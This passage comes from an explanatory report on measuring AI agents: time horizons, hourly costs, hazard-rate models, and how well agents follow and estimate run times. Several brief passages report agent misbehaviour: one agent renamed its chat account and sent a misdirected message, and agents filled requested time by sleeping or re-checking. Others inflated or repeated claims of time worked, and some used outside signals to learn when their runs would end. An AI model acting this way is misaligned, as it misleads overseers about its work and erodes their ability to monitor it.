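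These sums are small compared with the roughly $250,000 of human labour that METR estimates went into the speedrun. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that METR didn't test Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5, which were already available or arrived soon after. Agents running early-2026 models contributed little when working alone, and these results may well underestimate what current models can do.

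### The cost of an hour of human work

A time horizon can grow because models get better or because researchers spend more on each attempt. In December 2025, Ord tried to separate the two by calculating an hourly cost. He divides the cost *C* of an agent's attempt at a task by the task's human time *h*:

$$c = \frac{C}{h}$$

An agent's hourly cost is measured in human time, so an agent that costs $20 to run on a task that takes a person two hours costs $10 an hour, however long the agent runs. If the cost of an attempt rises only in proportion to the length of the task, the hourly cost stays the same and the agent remains just as competitive with people.

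To answer his question, Ord used METR's GPT-5 chart, which plots time horizon against cost. He couldn't use METR's total spending, because METR deliberately spends more than it needs to reach the plateau. For each model he looked for the "sweet spot", the point with the lowest hourly cost. Up to that point, a 10% increase in spending lengthens the horizon by more than 10%, and beyond it by less. He placed the start of the plateau where 10% more spending lengthens the horizon by only 1%.

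| Model | Lower hourly cost | Higher hourly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | $0.40 at the sweet spot | $13 at the start of the plateau |
| GPT-5 | $13 for 45-minute tasks | $120 for two-hour tasks |
| o3 | $40 at the sweet spot | $350 for 1.5-hour tasks |

The human software engineers in the chart cost at least $120 an hour. GPT-5 costs about $10 for a 45-minute task and $240 for a two-hour task, so a task less than three times as long costs about 25 times as much. An agent fails half the time on tasks at its 50% horizon, so an hour of successful work costs twice the figure in the table.

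Ord found that models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs. He considers this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially and that practical uses of agents will fall increasingly far behind METR's trend. He notes that the chart covers few models, that he did not plot hourly cost against release date, and that METR's prices for the OpenAI models were still estimates and may have been several times too high.

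Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that Ord looked only at models that were the best available when they came out. The cost of reaching a fixed level of capability then falls by very roughly five to ten times a year. On FrontierMath, a set of difficult maths problems, a score of about 27% took 43 million output tokens with o4-mini in April 2025 but only 5 million with GPT-5.2 that December. GPT-5.2 costs more per token, so the total cost fell by about a factor of three in eight months, a yearly rate at the lower end of Epoch AI's range.

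Ord and Epoch AI can both be right, because the first model to reach a horizon may cost more than a person and a later one may do the same work for less. If costs fell at Epoch AI's rates, o3's $350 an hour would drop below $120 within six to eight months. The practical use of each new horizon would then be delayed by less than a year, unless the starting costs keep rising. Epoch AI warns that cheaper models may do better on benchmarks than in real work, so the delay in real work could be longer.

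More recent costs are also less concerning, at least in cybersecurity. With a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI paid about $10 per run on average. Even the most expensive run, at less than $60, cost less than half an hour of work by the engineers in Ord's chart. The cost per success, which is the total spent on all attempts divided by the number that succeed, can still be high when the average cost per run is low. AISI found that the cost per success falls at first as the token limit rises, then increases once the extra tokens mostly prolong runs that have already gone wrong.

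### What money repairs and what it leaves out

A money budget avoids several problems with a budget set in hours. It includes the cost of all 64 short attempts rather than only the best one, and of GPUs as well as the model. It also lets a buyer compare spending the next dollar on an agent with spending it on a person.

The expenditure horizon is of limited use for deciding when to switch from an agent to a person. Suppose an agent achieves a 1% improvement for $500 and another 0.2% for a further $1,000, then stops improving, while a person charges $2,500 per 1%. The expenditure horizon is $3,000, the price at which a person also reaches 1.2%. But the buyer should switch to the person after the first $500, because the agent's last 0.2% costs twice what the person would charge. By then the agent has saved the buyer $2,000, which METR calls the "cost saving". METR thinks this measure better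 reflects an agent's economic value, but finds the expenditure horizon easier to explain and estimate.

Both measures compare a person working alone with an agent working alone. People who use agents well might do better than either, though METR's earlier work found that people sometimes did worse with AI help than without it. The expenditure horizon also stops working if agents become better value than people at every budget, because the two curves would then never cross.

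A money budget doesn't account for deadlines. If the shop's program must be ready by tomorrow morning, a programmer who needs 22 working hours will finish too late no matter how much the shop pays, while an agent might finish overnight with faster serving or several attempts in parallel. An agent that needs five days of experiments would also miss the deadline, even if it cost less than the programmer.

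Prices can also change while an agent's abilities stay the same. If a provider halves its token price, an agent whose only cost is tokens can do twice as much work on the same budget. In the NanoGPT runs, where tokens made up about 10% to 30% of most agents' costs, the same price cut would lower their costs by only about 5% to 15%. An expenditure horizon therefore needs a date and a list of prices, including the programmer's wage.

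## Whether agents fail because a task is long

Agents succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. METR's success curve compares different tasks, so it doesn't show how an agent's performance changes within a single run. An agent might fail a four-hour task because its work gets worse along the way. It might also work equally well throughout but have more chances to make a fatal mistake. Or the four-hour tasks might be harder from the start.

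If agents get worse as they go, it would help the shop owner to give each part of a long repair to a fresh agent. That wouldn't help if the repair is too hard from the start, because a fresh agent would fail too.

Researchers describe these possibilities with the hazard rate, the chance that an agent fails in the next minute of a task if it has not failed so far. An agent that wears out has a rising hazard rate.

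### The half-life model

The simplest assumption is that the hazard rate stays the same throughout a task. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that this roughly fits METR's data. Each agent then has a half-life, like a radioactive substance, and its chance of success on a task with human time *t* is

$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

where the half-life *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon. An agent with a half-life of one hour succeeds at 50% of one-hour tasks and 25% of two-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is the *t* at which the formula gives 0.8, which is 0.32 hours, or about 19 minutes. Its 99% horizon is only 52 seconds.

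Ord uses the model to explain why an agent that can do a day's work can't do two days' work just by doing the same again. If it has a 50% chance of getting Monday's work right, it has only a 25% chance of getting both Monday's and Tuesday's right. In the model, doubling the length of any task squares the chance of success, as we would expect if a long task were a chain of subtasks and failing one meant failing the whole task.

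The hazard in this model is the chance of failure per minute of human time, not per minute of run time. An agent with a one-hour half-life has a hazard of about 1.15% per human minute. Under the model, this agent would have an 89% chance of success on a task that takes a person ten minutes, even if the agent spent three hours on it.

Under the half-life model, then, agents don't wear out. They fail long tasks more often because there is more to get wrong.

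Ord judged by eye that his curve, which has one adjustable number, fit about as well overall as METR's, which has two, and he called for a formal test. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, the half-life model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, and METR measured 15. It does much worse for Claude Opus 4.5, predicting an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes when the published figure was 27.

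The model also fits METR's human baseliners badly. They succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks, so with a constant hazard their success rate would be about 6% at 12 hours, but it was still above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes. Another explanation, which he found less interesting, was that the baseliners differed in skill. Most successes on long tasks would then come from the most skilled people, and the group's success rate would fall more slowly than any one person's.

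### A hazard rate that appears to fall

In January 2026, Gus Hamilton fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which allows the hazard rate to change during a task. With *h* again as the 50% horizon, it is

$$S(t) = 2^{-(t/h)^k}$$

If *k* is 1, this is the half-life model. The hazard falls as the task goes on if *k* is below 1 and rises if *k* is above 1. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model. Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* gives about 0.6 as typical for agents and 0.37 for people. Hamilton's finding persuaded him, and he wrote in February 2026 that agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate".

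The choice of *k* makes a large difference away from the 50% horizon. For a horizon of one hour, the formula gives these chances of success:

| Human time of the task | Constant hazard (*k* = 1) | Agents (*k* = 0.6) | People (*k* = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 99% | 94% | 86% |
| 15 minutes | 84% | 74% | 66% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 9% | 22% |

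Taken literally, a falling hazard means that an agent that has got through the first hour is less likely to fail in the second. It also implies that agents are less reliable on short tasks. With *k* at 0.6, the 99% horizon drops from 52 seconds to about 3 seconds.

METR's logistic curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull curve, and both have two adjustable parameters. But the curves differ on short tasks, and the Weibull curve's 99% horizon is only one-twentieth as long as the logistic curve's. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull curve because he finds it more plausible in advance, and he concludes that horizons at 99% reliability are deeply uncertain. This uncertainty is a serious limitation for anyone delegating work that has to be right nearly every time.

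### Mixed difficulty produces the same curve

The hazard may only appear to fall. Suppose that half the tasks of every length are easy for an agent, with a half-life of four hours, and the other half are hard, with a half-life of 15 minutes. The hazard is constant within each task, but it appears to fall when the tasks are pooled.

| Human time | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
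| 15 minutes | 96% | 50% | 73% |
| 1 hour | 84% | 6% | 45% |
| 2 hours | 71% | 0.4% | 36% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 0% | 25% |

With a single constant hazard, doubling the length from one hour to two would square the success rate, from 45% to 20%. Here it falls only to 36%, because the agent has already failed nearly all the hard tasks at one hour, so few more failures are possible among them. Someone who saw only the last column would think that the agent became more reliable as it went on.

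Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao (2026) works it out for METR's curve in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, a preprint from November. When the curve's steepness is 1 or less, a suitable mixture of easy and hard tasks with constant hazards reproduces the curve exactly. A hazard that rises within every task can also produce the curve, at any steepness. More data of the same kind therefore could not rule out that agents wear out, even if it measured the curve perfectly.

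The effect is large enough to account for Hamilton's result. Zhao simulated tasks with constant hazards and mixed difficulty, fitted a Weibull curve to them, and got a *k* of 0.53, slightly lower than the 0.6 that changed Ord's mind.

### What repeated runs can add

Running the same task twice gives more information. In the example with easy and hard tasks, the chance that two runs of a one-hour task both succeed is 71% if the task is easy and 0.4% if it is hard. The average is 36%, the same as the success rate for a single run of a two-hour task. These two figures always match when the hazard is constant, because two one-hour runs then carry as much risk as one two-hour run.

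They stop matching if the hazard changes within a task. If it rises, the second hour of a long run is riskier than the first hour of a new run. Two successes at one hour are then more likely than one success at two hours, and the matching single task is shorter than two hours. If the hazard falls, the matching task is longer than two hours. In Zhao's model, the chance that two runs both succeed is

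$$S_2(t) = S(2^{1/k}\,t)$$

so the factor between the two task lengths gives *k*. A factor of 2 means a constant hazard.

Zhao applied this to the runs METR published for the original suite and TH1.1. For GPT-5 on the original suite, two runs of a task both succeeded about as often as one run of a task 23% longer. That corresponds to a *k* of about 3.3, which means the hazard rises steeply. The factor, 1.23 here, is low because repeated runs of a task usually have the same outcome, as Nguyen and Fithian had already noticed.

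No model showed a clearly falling hazard, though Zhao notes that this is not evidence against one. On the original suite, all five of the strongest models had a factor clearly below 2. The results are weaker on TH1.1, where three of the five strong models that Zhao could test in the same way had a factor clearly below 2. When Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on, none of the ten strong models did, even with a less strict choice of runs.

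These results depend on assumptions that nobody can check with METR's data:

- **Repeated runs of a task are independent.** If METR starts several runs together and a server fault ruins them all, the runs agree for a reason that has nothing to do with the task. This makes the hazard look as if it rises. Zhao therefore relied on pairs of runs from batches started at least an hour apart, but some faults could affect several batches.
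- **The mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length.** METR's short and long tasks come from different collections, so this is doubtful.
- **A task that takes a person one hour behaves like the first hour of a longer one.** METR never tests the same task at two lengths. Without this assumption, a *k* above 1 may only mean that difficulty for an agent grows faster than human time, and nothing need go wrong as the run proceeds.

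Any claim that agents wear out depends mostly on the third assumption. The negative result, that a falling hazard doesn't follow from METR's curve, is better supported, because the example above is enough to show it. The evidence for a rising hazard comes from a single author's reanalysis, much of which AI assistants derived and coded. As a remedy, Zhao proposes running the same task repeatedly at several lengths, stopping at different points along the way.

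### Making the same task longer

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) lengthened a simple task. They gave models a dictionary that paired common words with numbers. At each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The model didn't have to plan, and every turn required the same work.

All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting all of the first 15 turns right. If its accuracy had stayed at 99% per turn, that chance would have taken 69 turns to fall below 50%. Accuracy on individual turns declined as the task went on, so the length of the task itself seems to have made the model less accurate.

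To find the cause, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's earlier answers. The more mistakes they inserted, the lower the model's accuracy was at turn 100. When all the earlier answers were correct, very large models were still almost perfectly accurate at turn 100. Their own earlier errors had therefore reduced their accuracy far more than the number of turns had. The researchers call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning. Qwen3 models that reason in writing before they answer did not show it.

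Reasoning also let models do many more steps in a single turn. GPT-5 managed 2,176 additions with at least 80% accuracy, and Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432. Both models are from 2025. Most current agents reason before they act, so the collapse after 15 turns is weak evidence of how they would perform.

Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, measured each kind of mistake separately. Qwen3-8B, a small model run without written reasoning, processed 400 records one after another. For each record it had to increase a counter, add two numbers and say whether the record's code had appeared before. The model never got the counter wrong in 8,000 steps, and its addition errors stayed roughly level. But the hazard of an error in recognising repeated codes rose from 0.19% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second.

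Much of that rise came from the design of the task. Codes that had last appeared 150 or 300 steps earlier could only come up late in the run, and the model tended to miss these. It missed recent repeats no more often at the end than at the beginning. The model also reported new codes as old 39 times in the second half and once in the first, perhaps because it had more codes to confuse them with. Late steps can therefore be harder than early ones even when the instructions stay the same.

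Serval also made the reliable part, the counter, fail in all 20 runs by putting a block of irrelevant text before every step. In another test, Serval changed the counter once, and the model carried the wrong value forward in every run. When each message included a reminder of the right value, the model recovered within two steps. So a long run in which someone regularly restores the correct state may be safer than a short one with a mistake in its history.

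In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) tested nine small or older models on tasks of 2 to 32 steps. In one task, the agent had to follow a hidden chain by inspecting each link to find the next. GPT-4o-mini always succeeded when the chain had four links, but only 7% of the time when it had 16. Average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 44% in the last third. Mittal interprets this as a rising hazard, meaning that an agent that has succeeded so far becomes more likely to fail at the next step as the run goes on.

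That interpretation is doubtful because a hazard rate counts only runs that have not failed yet, while Mittal's averages seem to include steps after the first error. He reports that agents rarely recover from an error, so accuracy would fall even if the hazard were constant. His comparison of full and shortened histories is more useful. Success fell faster with task length when he shortened the history the agent could see than when the agent kept all of it. Cutting the history therefore removed information the agent needed, and too much text was not the main problem in these tasks.

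Newer models' success rates fall much less on long chains. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on chains of up to 20 small jobs, such as renewing an expired login and then fetching a reading, in a simulated online service. Across the models, the success rate was 92.9% for single jobs and 74.4% for chains of 20. If each job had failed independently at its usual rate, only 41.4% of the chains would have succeeded. The 74.4% excludes two simulated services in which no model had passed most of the longest chains. Including them lowers the rate to 60.9%, still well above the prediction.

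Part of the gap comes from the grading, which could pass a chain without checking every intermediate job. Successful runs on the longest chains used a median of 14 calls to the service, fewer than one per job. In 77% of the failed runs, the agent brought the service to the correct final state but then gave a wrong or incomplete final answer. Nearly all of these failures came from two of the simulated services. A longer chain gives the agent more chances to meet a job it can't do, but some jobs add more risk than others.

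### When a long run is a symptom

All these experiments set the length of the task in advance. The length of an agent's actual run also depends on the agent's mistakes. Wang and colleagues call the first the required horizon and the second the realized horizon. They illustrate the difference with a hypothetical example in which repeated failures turn twenty operations into eighty.

The agent that renamed its chat account "Alex Turner" is a real example. It took 98 actions in 22 minutes, but only the renaming and the misdirected message changed anything outside the agent. Most of the run came after the agent had gone wrong.

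This may be common. In 95 failed runs, the researchers found that the original fault typically occurred 18% of the way through, and the failure typically became visible after another 67% of the run. An AI model annotated the runs by looking for the earliest fault that could explain each failure, which biases the results towards early faults. Even so, these runs don't resemble those of an agent that works well for hours before its performance declines.

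If mistakes make runs longer, comparing long and short runs will exaggerate how much length causes failure. *Adaptive Consistency Graph for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) reports an agent that answered 88.7% of difficult search questions correctly when it finished within 20 actions, and 6.9% when it took 61 to 100. The agent finished the easy questions early, and the long runs contain the hard questions and the ones it got stuck on, so the gap doesn't show that stopping at 20 actions would keep the success rate near 89%. *Fara-1.5* (2026), on a family of models that operate a computer, similarly attributes its smaller models' longer average runs mostly to their higher failure rate. Very short runs also tended to fail in that study, because the agent answered too soon.

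Measuring length from a reference solution avoids part of this problem, since an agent's mistakes can't lengthen it. *InteractiveWorld* (2026) used this measure on 120 tasks with eight models and still found less success on longer tasks. The paper warns that this doesn't prove that length causes failure, because the longer tasks may also be harder in other ways.

In *Beyond Resolution Rates*, Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026) studied 9,374 runs by 19 coding agents, nearly all of which had attempted the same 500 software issues. They found the usual link between long runs and failure when they compared one agent's runs across different issues, but when they compared different agents on the same issue, the successful runs tended to be longer. This may be because better agents do more checking, so it doesn't show that a given agent would succeed more often if it ran for longer.

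Two agents in the same harness took almost the same number of actions on one issue that needed a one-line repair. Claude 4 Sonnet took 37 actions to read the code, reproduce the fault, make one edit and test it. GPT-4 took 36, introduced 28 syntax errors and never ran the project's tests.

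## Whether agents can follow and estimate their own run time

A run can be long because the task needs it, because the agent keeps making mistakes, or because the user asked for a long run. To follow an instruction like "work on this for two hours", an agent must be able to track how much time has passed, but a language model has no internal clock.

### How a model tells the time

*Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) lists the information a model has about time while it writes. The model can draw on its training data for roughly how long tasks take people, and it can read the current time if the software supplies it. It has no information about its own writing speed or how long it has been writing.

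*Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) points out that a model with a known, fixed speed could calculate elapsed time from the number of tokens it has written. But serving speeds vary, and the model has no access to its current speed. The method also misses time spent waiting for the user, because the model writes no tokens then.

Agents have more information about elapsed time because their tools' output includes timing details. A test program may print that it finished in 2.34 seconds, and a list of files shows when each one last changed. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko found such cues in every transcript (the record of a run) they examined. Transcript length is another clue. In a preliminary study of 200 runs per harness, the number of visible events had a correlation of 0.91 with run time in Claude Code but only 0.52 in Codex.

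An agent that knows the time may still not take it into account. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) tested 18 models in conversations with gaps between messages and found that they often ignored the gaps when deciding whether to use a tool again. If the shop owner asks about stock levels on Monday and again on Tuesday, such an agent might repeat Monday's figures without checking again.

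### Following a requested duration

*AgentTime*, published in October 2026, contains 222 tasks from 18 existing benchmarks, including exam questions, software repairs, office work and AI research. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko removed the benchmarks' own time limits and told agents to work for the "full" time requested, given in minutes or hours. Each agent attempted each task three times from scratch, with a different requested time on each attempt. For a given task, each requested time was typically four times the previous one, for example 1.25, 5 and 20 minutes. Across all tasks, the requested times ranged from about a minute to 60 hours.

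An external timer measured how long each run lasted. Nobody told an agent to continue if it stopped early, but a hidden cutoff ended any run that reached twice the longest run time requested for that task.

The researchers counted a run as on time if it came within 5% of the request. They also calculated a typical deviation. If *R* is the requested time, *T* is the actual run time and there are *n* runs, it is

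$$D = \exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\ln\frac{T_i}{R_i}\right|\right)$$

A run that takes twice the requested time and one that takes half of it both count as off by a factor of 2. An agent that is always exactly on time scores 1.

| Agent | On time | Early | Late | Typical deviation | Slope within a task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (Codex) | 63% | 3% | 34% | 1.18 | 0.90 |
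| GPT-5.6 Sol (Codex) | 39% | 13% | 48% | 1.77 | 0.58 |
| Fable 5.1 (Claude Code) | 4% | 55% | 41% | 2.86 | 0.24 |

The slope *β* describes how run time changes when the same task comes with a longer request:

$$\ln T = a_{\text{task}} + \beta \ln R$$

A slope of 1 means that doubling the requested time doubles the run time, and a slope of 0 means that the requested time has no effect. When the requested time was 16 times as long, Astra ran 12.1 times as long, Sol 5.0 times and Fable 1.9 times. Runs have to be compared within a task because the harder tasks came with longer requested times and would have taken longer anyway. Pooling all the tasks raises Fable's slope to 0.59.

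Fable mostly ran for as long as the task needed, not for the time requested. It ran over on 79% of the shortest requests and stopped early on 89% of the longest. The requested time had much more effect on open-ended tasks, where there is always something left to improve. The slope of run time against requested time was 0.77 on the five open-ended benchmarks and 0.16 on the other 13.

The 5% rule is strict for short requests, since an agent asked to work for 75 seconds can be off by less than four seconds. Most of Astra's misses were small overruns on a task's shortest request. For a user who only wants the agent to work for at least 95% of the requested time, 97% of Astra's runs would be acceptable, as would 87% of Sol's and 45% of Fable's.

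Sol and Astra ran in the same harness, so the difference between them comes from the models. To find out whether Claude Code was responsible for Fable's results, the researchers swapped the harnesses on 34 tasks. In Claude Code, the slope was 0.78 for Astra and 0.07 for Fable. In Codex, it was 0.92 for Astra and 0.23 for Fable. Changing the model therefore changed the slope far more than changing the harness did. Astra was still on time less often in Claude Code (27% of runs) than in Codex (61%), although the swapped runs also went through a different provider.

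In both harnesses, Fable tended to think first and count time only from its first clock check. When asked to take 75 seconds on one chemistry question, it thought for ten minutes, checked the clock to pace itself, and answered after 15 minutes.

### On time but not working

An agent can run for the requested time without working throughout. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko read the transcripts of on-time runs and counted an agent as working if, in the last fifth of the run, its result changed or a job the task needed was running. Excluding exam questions, they could classify 49 of Astra's on-time runs. Astra was working in only 11 of these. It re-checked earlier work in 24, and in the other 14 it appeared to have finished and then put itself to sleep. Sol slept in 3 of 13 such runs. Fable had only four such runs and was working in all of them.

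Astra slept in 14 (9%) of its 158 runs with readable transcripts and re-checked earlier work in 74 (47%). These runs include exam questions and runs that missed the requested time. Sleeping was more common in the smaller group, where it accounted for 29% of the on-time runs. That group comes mostly from three benchmarks, so the share could be quite different for other work.

Re-checking an answer may reveal a mistake, but it can also just fill time. Fable was asked to spend 75 seconds on one science question, answered after about 20 seconds, and then kept checking the clock until the time had passed.

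Sleeping is appropriate in some tasks. Microsoft describes monitoring tasks, such as buying concert tickets once they go on sale, in which an agent should wait until something changes. But Astra slept after it appeared to have finished, so it probably had nothing to wait for. Part of the problem is the instruction, since an agent that finishes in ten minutes can only work for a "full" hour by finding something else to do.

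### When more time improves the result

The longest run time requested for a task was typically 16 times the shortest. Depending on the agent, the score was the same at both for 62% to 64% of tasks, higher at the longest for 23% to 25%, and lower for about one task in seven or eight. If chance raised about as many scores as it lowered, the extra time itself helped on only about one task in ten.

Extra time could still be useful more generally, since almost a quarter of these tasks were exam questions and many others had a pass-or-fail score, which can't rise once the agent has passed. On OSWorld task 038, Fable scored 36% when asked to work for 15 minutes and 100% when asked to work for an hour. There was only one run at each length, so chance may have played a part here too.

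The evidence that more time helps is stronger for open-ended work. In *OWE-Bench*, Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026) gave agents 26 engineering tasks with no pass mark, such as designing an aircraft. All six models they ran with different time limits scored higher with more time.

They also changed only the time limit they told Claude Opus 5.5 it had. Doubling the stated limit from four hours to eight raised its score on a 100-point scale by 14.3 points for the aircraft and by 7.1 for a task on forecasting storm surges. No run reached its limit, and most of the eight-hour runs finished within four hours. With the shorter limit, Opus often stopped work on the aircraft after about an hour. The stated limit seems to have changed how much work Opus planned to do. GLM-5.3, by contrast, worked on the aircraft for the same time and scored the same whether the limit was 8 or 16 hours.

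Claude Fable 5.2 used 82% to 88% of its allotted time whether Cole and colleagues gave it the full limit or 1/128 of it. This is a slope close to 1, compared with Fable 5.1's 0.24 in *AgentTime*. Fable 5.2 is a newer model, and it was given a time limit, whereas Fable 5.1 was asked to work for a full period. The kind of task probably matters too, since Fable 5.1 followed such requests better when the work was open-ended.

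Extra work can also make the result worse. On the aircraft task, some agents continued past their best design and submitted a poorer one.

### Forecasting a run

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also asked the agents how long each task would take them, and compared the answers with the actual times from the runs described earlier, which had no time limit. The median forecast was 15 minutes for all three agents.

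| Agent | Median run time | Forecasts that were too long | Typical error | Average overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 13 minutes | 63% | factor of 2.6 | factor of 1.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 10 minutes | 66% | factor of 2.9 | factor of 1.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 minutes | 83% | factor of 3.8 | factor of 3 |

People, by contrast, tend to underestimate how long their own tasks will take. Sol's error is fairly consistent, so dividing its forecasts by three would remove much of it. A similar correction would do little for Fable and Astra, because they sometimes overestimate and sometimes underestimate. Astra's forecasts were far less accurate than its timekeeping, probably because an agent can use a clock to know when to stop but not to judge how much work a task contains.

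A forecast can also be right by luck. In a preliminary study, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both predicted that they would need about an hour and a half to rebuild most programs from scratch, regardless of how long each rebuild actually took. Opus's runs happened to average about that long, so its forecasts looked accurate. GPT-5.5 finished much sooner, so the same guess was about four times too long.

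Garikaparthi found larger errors in April 2026 with older models. On 68 tasks that took between 1 and 90 seconds, the median estimate was 6.1 times too long for GPT-5 and 3.6 times too long for GPT-4o. Garikaparthi also asked GPT-5 which task in each of 11 pairs would take it longer. In every pair, the task that looked harder was the quicker one, and GPT-5 was right about only two pairs. This suggests that it judged by apparent difficulty, although in some pairs the real difference was less than a second.

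Garikaparthi reports run-time estimates that were 5 to 10 times off on six agentic tasks, such as building a web page or debugging a project, but the detailed results vary more. GPT-5's estimates were 5.9 to 26 times too long, while GPT-4o's were too short on three of the six tasks. GPT-4o's four longest runs all lasted 609 to 616 seconds, so something may have cut them off after ten minutes, which the model could hardly have predicted.

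Forecasting may not have improved greatly between April and October, because GPT-5's agentic runs lasted only 41 to 75 seconds and agents overestimate short tasks the most. In *your agents are not time aware*, a preliminary post from August 2026, Sol's forecasts were 9.9 times too long on tasks it completed successfully. By October the figure for the same model was about 3 on a revised set of tasks, so the choice of tasks and runs affects the result.

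### Whose time a forecast describes

A question about how long a task takes is ambiguous unless it specifies who will do the task. In another preliminary study of 4,100 text-only sessions, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked models how long a task would take "you" or "a skilled human professional". Fable 5's estimates were about four times as long for the professional as for itself, and Sol's were about three times as long. Replacing "complete" with "finish" changed the estimates by only around 10%.

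The gap between the models' time estimates for themselves and for people was widest on large tasks. Fable 5 estimated that rebuilding LuaJIT, a program that runs Lua code, would take it 8 hours and a person 4,000 hours, or about two years of full-time work. On short tasks, the models didn't expect to be faster than people. On OSWorld tasks, they expected people to be faster, but that no longer matches Astra's results.

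So although the models misjudge their own run time, they do distinguish it from human time. The study did not compare their estimates of how long professionals would take with timed human work, so it doesn't show that a model could replace baseliners. Anyone who asks a model for a time estimate should at least specify whether they mean human time or the model's run time.

### Estimating a finished run

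Agents are much better at saying how long a finished run took, as long as they can see evidence of the time. Asked about their own runs of 23 tasks, agents gave almost exact answers when they had a tool that returned the elapsed time. Without the tool, Sol's estimates were typically off by a factor of only 1.07.

After the researchers removed timestamps and other time cues from the transcript, Sol's typical error rose to a factor of 5.4, and Fable's and Astra's rose to about 2.6. In 29 of 46 cases, Astra gave a number only after a second request. This version of the transcript also left out the models' hidden reasoning, so the missing time cues may not explain the whole increase in error. The errors were largest on exam questions. Without those questions, the typical error was a factor of 1.4 for Astra, 1.7 for Sol and 2.0 for Fable.

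An agent's report of how long it worked is therefore weak evidence unless it had a clock. An agent can also repeat a figure from another agent. The August post describes a case in AI Village, a project in which several agents work together. One agent claimed to have worked for "80+ minutes" when 74 had passed. A second agent confirmed the figure within 25 seconds, and a third then adopted it.

### Run length as a measure of obedience

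Suppose each of the three agents runs for 30 minutes when the shop owner asks for 30 minutes of work on the reordering program. If the owner asks for eight hours instead, the slopes predict runs of about six hours for Astra, two and a half for Sol and one for Fable. All three might deliver the same repair, and its human time would still be four hours. Astra's run would be the longest because Astra follows the instruction most closely, so run time partly measures how well an agent follows instructions.

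The people running an agent can also extend its run. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* quotes a note from the leaderboard of PostTrainBench, a test of how well agents train small models. According to the note, someone manually prompted GPT-5.5 to continue each time it stopped before its time was up, so the length of the run depended on the person as well as the agent.

An agent that follows instructions about how long to run is still useful to people who plan around it, but this ability also carries risk. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko cite an investigation of agents that used an outside signal to find out when their runs would end. Those agents are believed to come from OpenAI's internal runs. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko's own experiments did not test whether agents use control over their run time to deceive anyone.

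Each agent attempted each task only once per requested run time, with one wording of the instruction and at maximum reasoning effort. The harness swap covered only requests of up to 80 minutes, and only four of the 222 tasks came with requests for more than 8.3 hours of work. Astra's close timekeeping is therefore well established for short runs but may not hold when a user asks for several days of work.

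## Claims that an agent worked for hours, days or a simulated year

Since 2025, AI developers have announced agent runs that lasted a day, a week or longer. These announcements report run time, while METR's time horizon is measured in human time, and people have mistaken each for the other.

Axios' *Anthropic's latest Claude model can work for 30 hours on its own* (2025) treats a longer run as a sign of greater ability. It calls Claude Sonnet 4.5's 30 hours "a big step up" from the seven hours of Claude Opus 4. Sonnet 4.5 may well be the better model, but the run times can't show that unless both models finished comparable tasks. A model can also run longer because it is slower or makes more mistakes.

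The gu-log blog post *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026) mistakenly compares "5 hours vs 42 minutes" as if both figures measured how long the agent runs. The five hours is METR's horizon for Claude Opus 4.5, which the post correctly explains is the time a person would need. The 42 minutes is the length of an unusually long turn in Claude Code.

### Four announcements

The developers of four well-known long runs disclosed very different amounts about them. A dash means that the announcement did not give the information.

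| Run | Length | Agents at once | Human help during the run | Result | Check on the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | more than 30 hours | – | – | about 11,000 lines of code, according to the press | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | more than 24 hours | – | – | – | – |
| Cursor's web browser | about a week | hundreds, about 2,000 at the peak | none | over 1 million lines of code | an outside developer tried it |
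| Port of Bun | 11 days | about 64 at the peak | one engineer monitored and corrected the agents | over 1 million lines of code | an existing test suite, then real use |

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.5*, from 29 September 2025, describes the first run in a single sentence, saying the company had observed the model "maintaining focus for more than 30 hours on complex, multi-step tasks". Edwards (2025) pointed out in *Anthropic says its new AI model “maintained focus” for 30 hours* that the company gave no specific details about the tasks. A press report from the same day, *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 4.5 in latest bid for AI agents*, cites Anthropic as saying that the run produced about 11,000 lines of code and that the model stopped only when it had completed the task.

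Eleven thousand lines is not much code for 30 hours. If a line is about ten tokens long, a Claude model writing at the typical speed in the developers' sessions described earlier would need about 40 minutes to write them. The remaining 29 hours may have gone into reasoning, testing and rewriting, or into failed attempts and waiting. How long a person would need is just as unclear. A programmer might take weeks or months to write 11,000 good lines, in which case "30 hours" understates how much work the model did. A customer quoted in the announcement links the model's 30 hours of coding to "months of complex architectural work", but neither figure can be calculated from the other.

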